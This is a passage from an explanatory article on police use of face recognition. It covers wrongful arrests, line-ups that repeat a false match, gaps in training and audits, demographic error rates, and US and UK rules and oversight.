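| Lipps | Required a source for the probe; shown the CCTV image and the neck | Checking her travel and bank records |
| Killinger | Withheld the "100%" | Accepting his driving licence |

The changes in the middle column might not have prevented an arrest. O'Connell's force already had a written order to treat results only as investigative leads, so he might have ignored a warning on the screen as well.

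The line-up in Dillon's case repeated the search's error. The system had selected Dillon because he resembled the suspect, and the police then picked five other people who resembled Dillon. He was therefore likely to look more like the suspect than the others did, whether or not he was guilty. The ACLU says witnesses picked the wrong person in this way in more than half of 15 known wrongful arrests in the US.

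A line-up can lose much of its value when a face search found the suspect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a witness picks the culprit from six photographs 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through a tip, and he looks no more like the culprit than the other five do, the witness might pick him 8% of the time if he is innocent. Being picked then multiplies the odds that he is guilty by 0.60/0.08, or 7.5. If a face search found him, the witness might pick him by mistake 40% of the time, and being picked multiplies the odds by only 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. A witness may remember something the camera missed, so the ACLU goes slightly too far in arguing that such an identification merely repeats the match. But the identification is still weak evidence, and police in these cases treated it as strong.

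### Training and audits

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2023 that seven law enforcement agencies had started using face recognition services without requiring training. The figure mentioned earlier, that only 5% of the FBI staff with access had completed training, comes from this audit.

British users get more training, but in a government survey of 779 people with access to the Police National Database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. About a third of officers wrongly thought that a match counts as legal evidence of identity, or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the figures may not represent the rest.

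The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, found in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that the least experienced investigators were often the ones who did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. Biometric Update reports that these investigators are also more likely to request searches. Teaching them the rule would help, but it would not make them better at telling two faces apart.

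Police also rely on training to protect people from bias in the algorithm, which in tests had false positive rates of 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec facevacs dbscan id v55* expresses confidence that training and established procedures protect the public from it.

Review can lower the number of false matches without making the system fairer. At these rates, 10,000 searches would produce 550 false positives for Black faces and four for white faces. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in each group, 110 and about one remain, so the ratio is still well over 100 to 1. The ratio could get worse if reviewers found one group's faces harder to compare. Police raised the system's threshold in 2024, which reduced false positives, but they lowered it again within the month because the higher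 threshold had also reduced successful matches.

Audits could show whether reviewers make up for these errors, but many forces don't do them. Each force must audit 1% of its search records. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none. Police Scotland does not audit its searches, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use*.

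### Rules that say little about the screen

American rules mostly limit what police may do with a match. At least twenty jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, ban police use of face recognition, and several states restrict it. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police had arrested the plaintiff for cheque fraud although he had not been at the bank (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The ruling allows his lawsuit to continue but does not decide it.

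Many police forces already had such a rule. The sheriff whose office ran the search in Dillon's case told local news that he would probably kick out any officer who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The order in Jacksonville Beach required officers to make their own identification, but an officer could comply by looking at two photographs and agreeing with the system. According to the ACLU, the order did not tell officers how to judge the quality of a probe image, what evidence to look for, or how to arrange a line-up after a search.

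Detroit adopted a more specific rule after the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020. Police held Williams for about thirty hours after a false match and a line-up that repeated the error. He sued, and the city settled in 2024. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a search result followed only by a photo line-up, and Indiana has the same restriction. The rule directly addresses the failure in Dillon's case, but it does not make the first comparison more accurate.

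Britain has no specific law on police face recognition, but the government plans one. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces an independent watchdog that will be able to pause deployments. Police will also have to show independent evidence that the technology does not discriminate, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Testing only the algorithm would not meet the need described in the previous section, because it would leave out the reviewers and their screen.

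The American and British rules described here cover corroboration, oversight and the algorithm. Neither these rules nor the EU's two-person requirement covers the screen design choices that researchers have tested, so an agency can follow all of them and still show reviewers a blurred probe image under a large "93% match".

### What the published results leave out

London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests with live face recognition in the year to September 2025. That figure shows the cameras find people, but not how well officers check alerts. To judge those checks, the public would need to know how many alerts were false and how many false alerts led to a stop. The British government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions that result from live face recognition.

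According to Computer Weekly, South Wales Police says its live cameras have never led to a wrongful arrest and have produced no false alerts for several years. If so, its officers have had no recent false alerts to catch, so their recent record can't show whether they would catch one. The claim about false alerts depends on how the force finds out that an alert was false.

HMICFRS found that police forces generally could not show that using face recognition to search stored images had improved their performance. Inspectors found a few cases where officers had relied too heavily on a match, but could not establish whether bias in the algorithm had led to any wrongful arrests.

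In the United States, lawsuits over face recognition reveal errors but not how many searches ended well. Clare Garvie, now at the Policing Project, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests. Nobody can turn that into an error rate without knowing how many arrests followed a search. The true number is probably higher, since people can challenge a match only if they learn that police used one, and an ACLU official says that officers sometimes deliberately avoid recording that they did.
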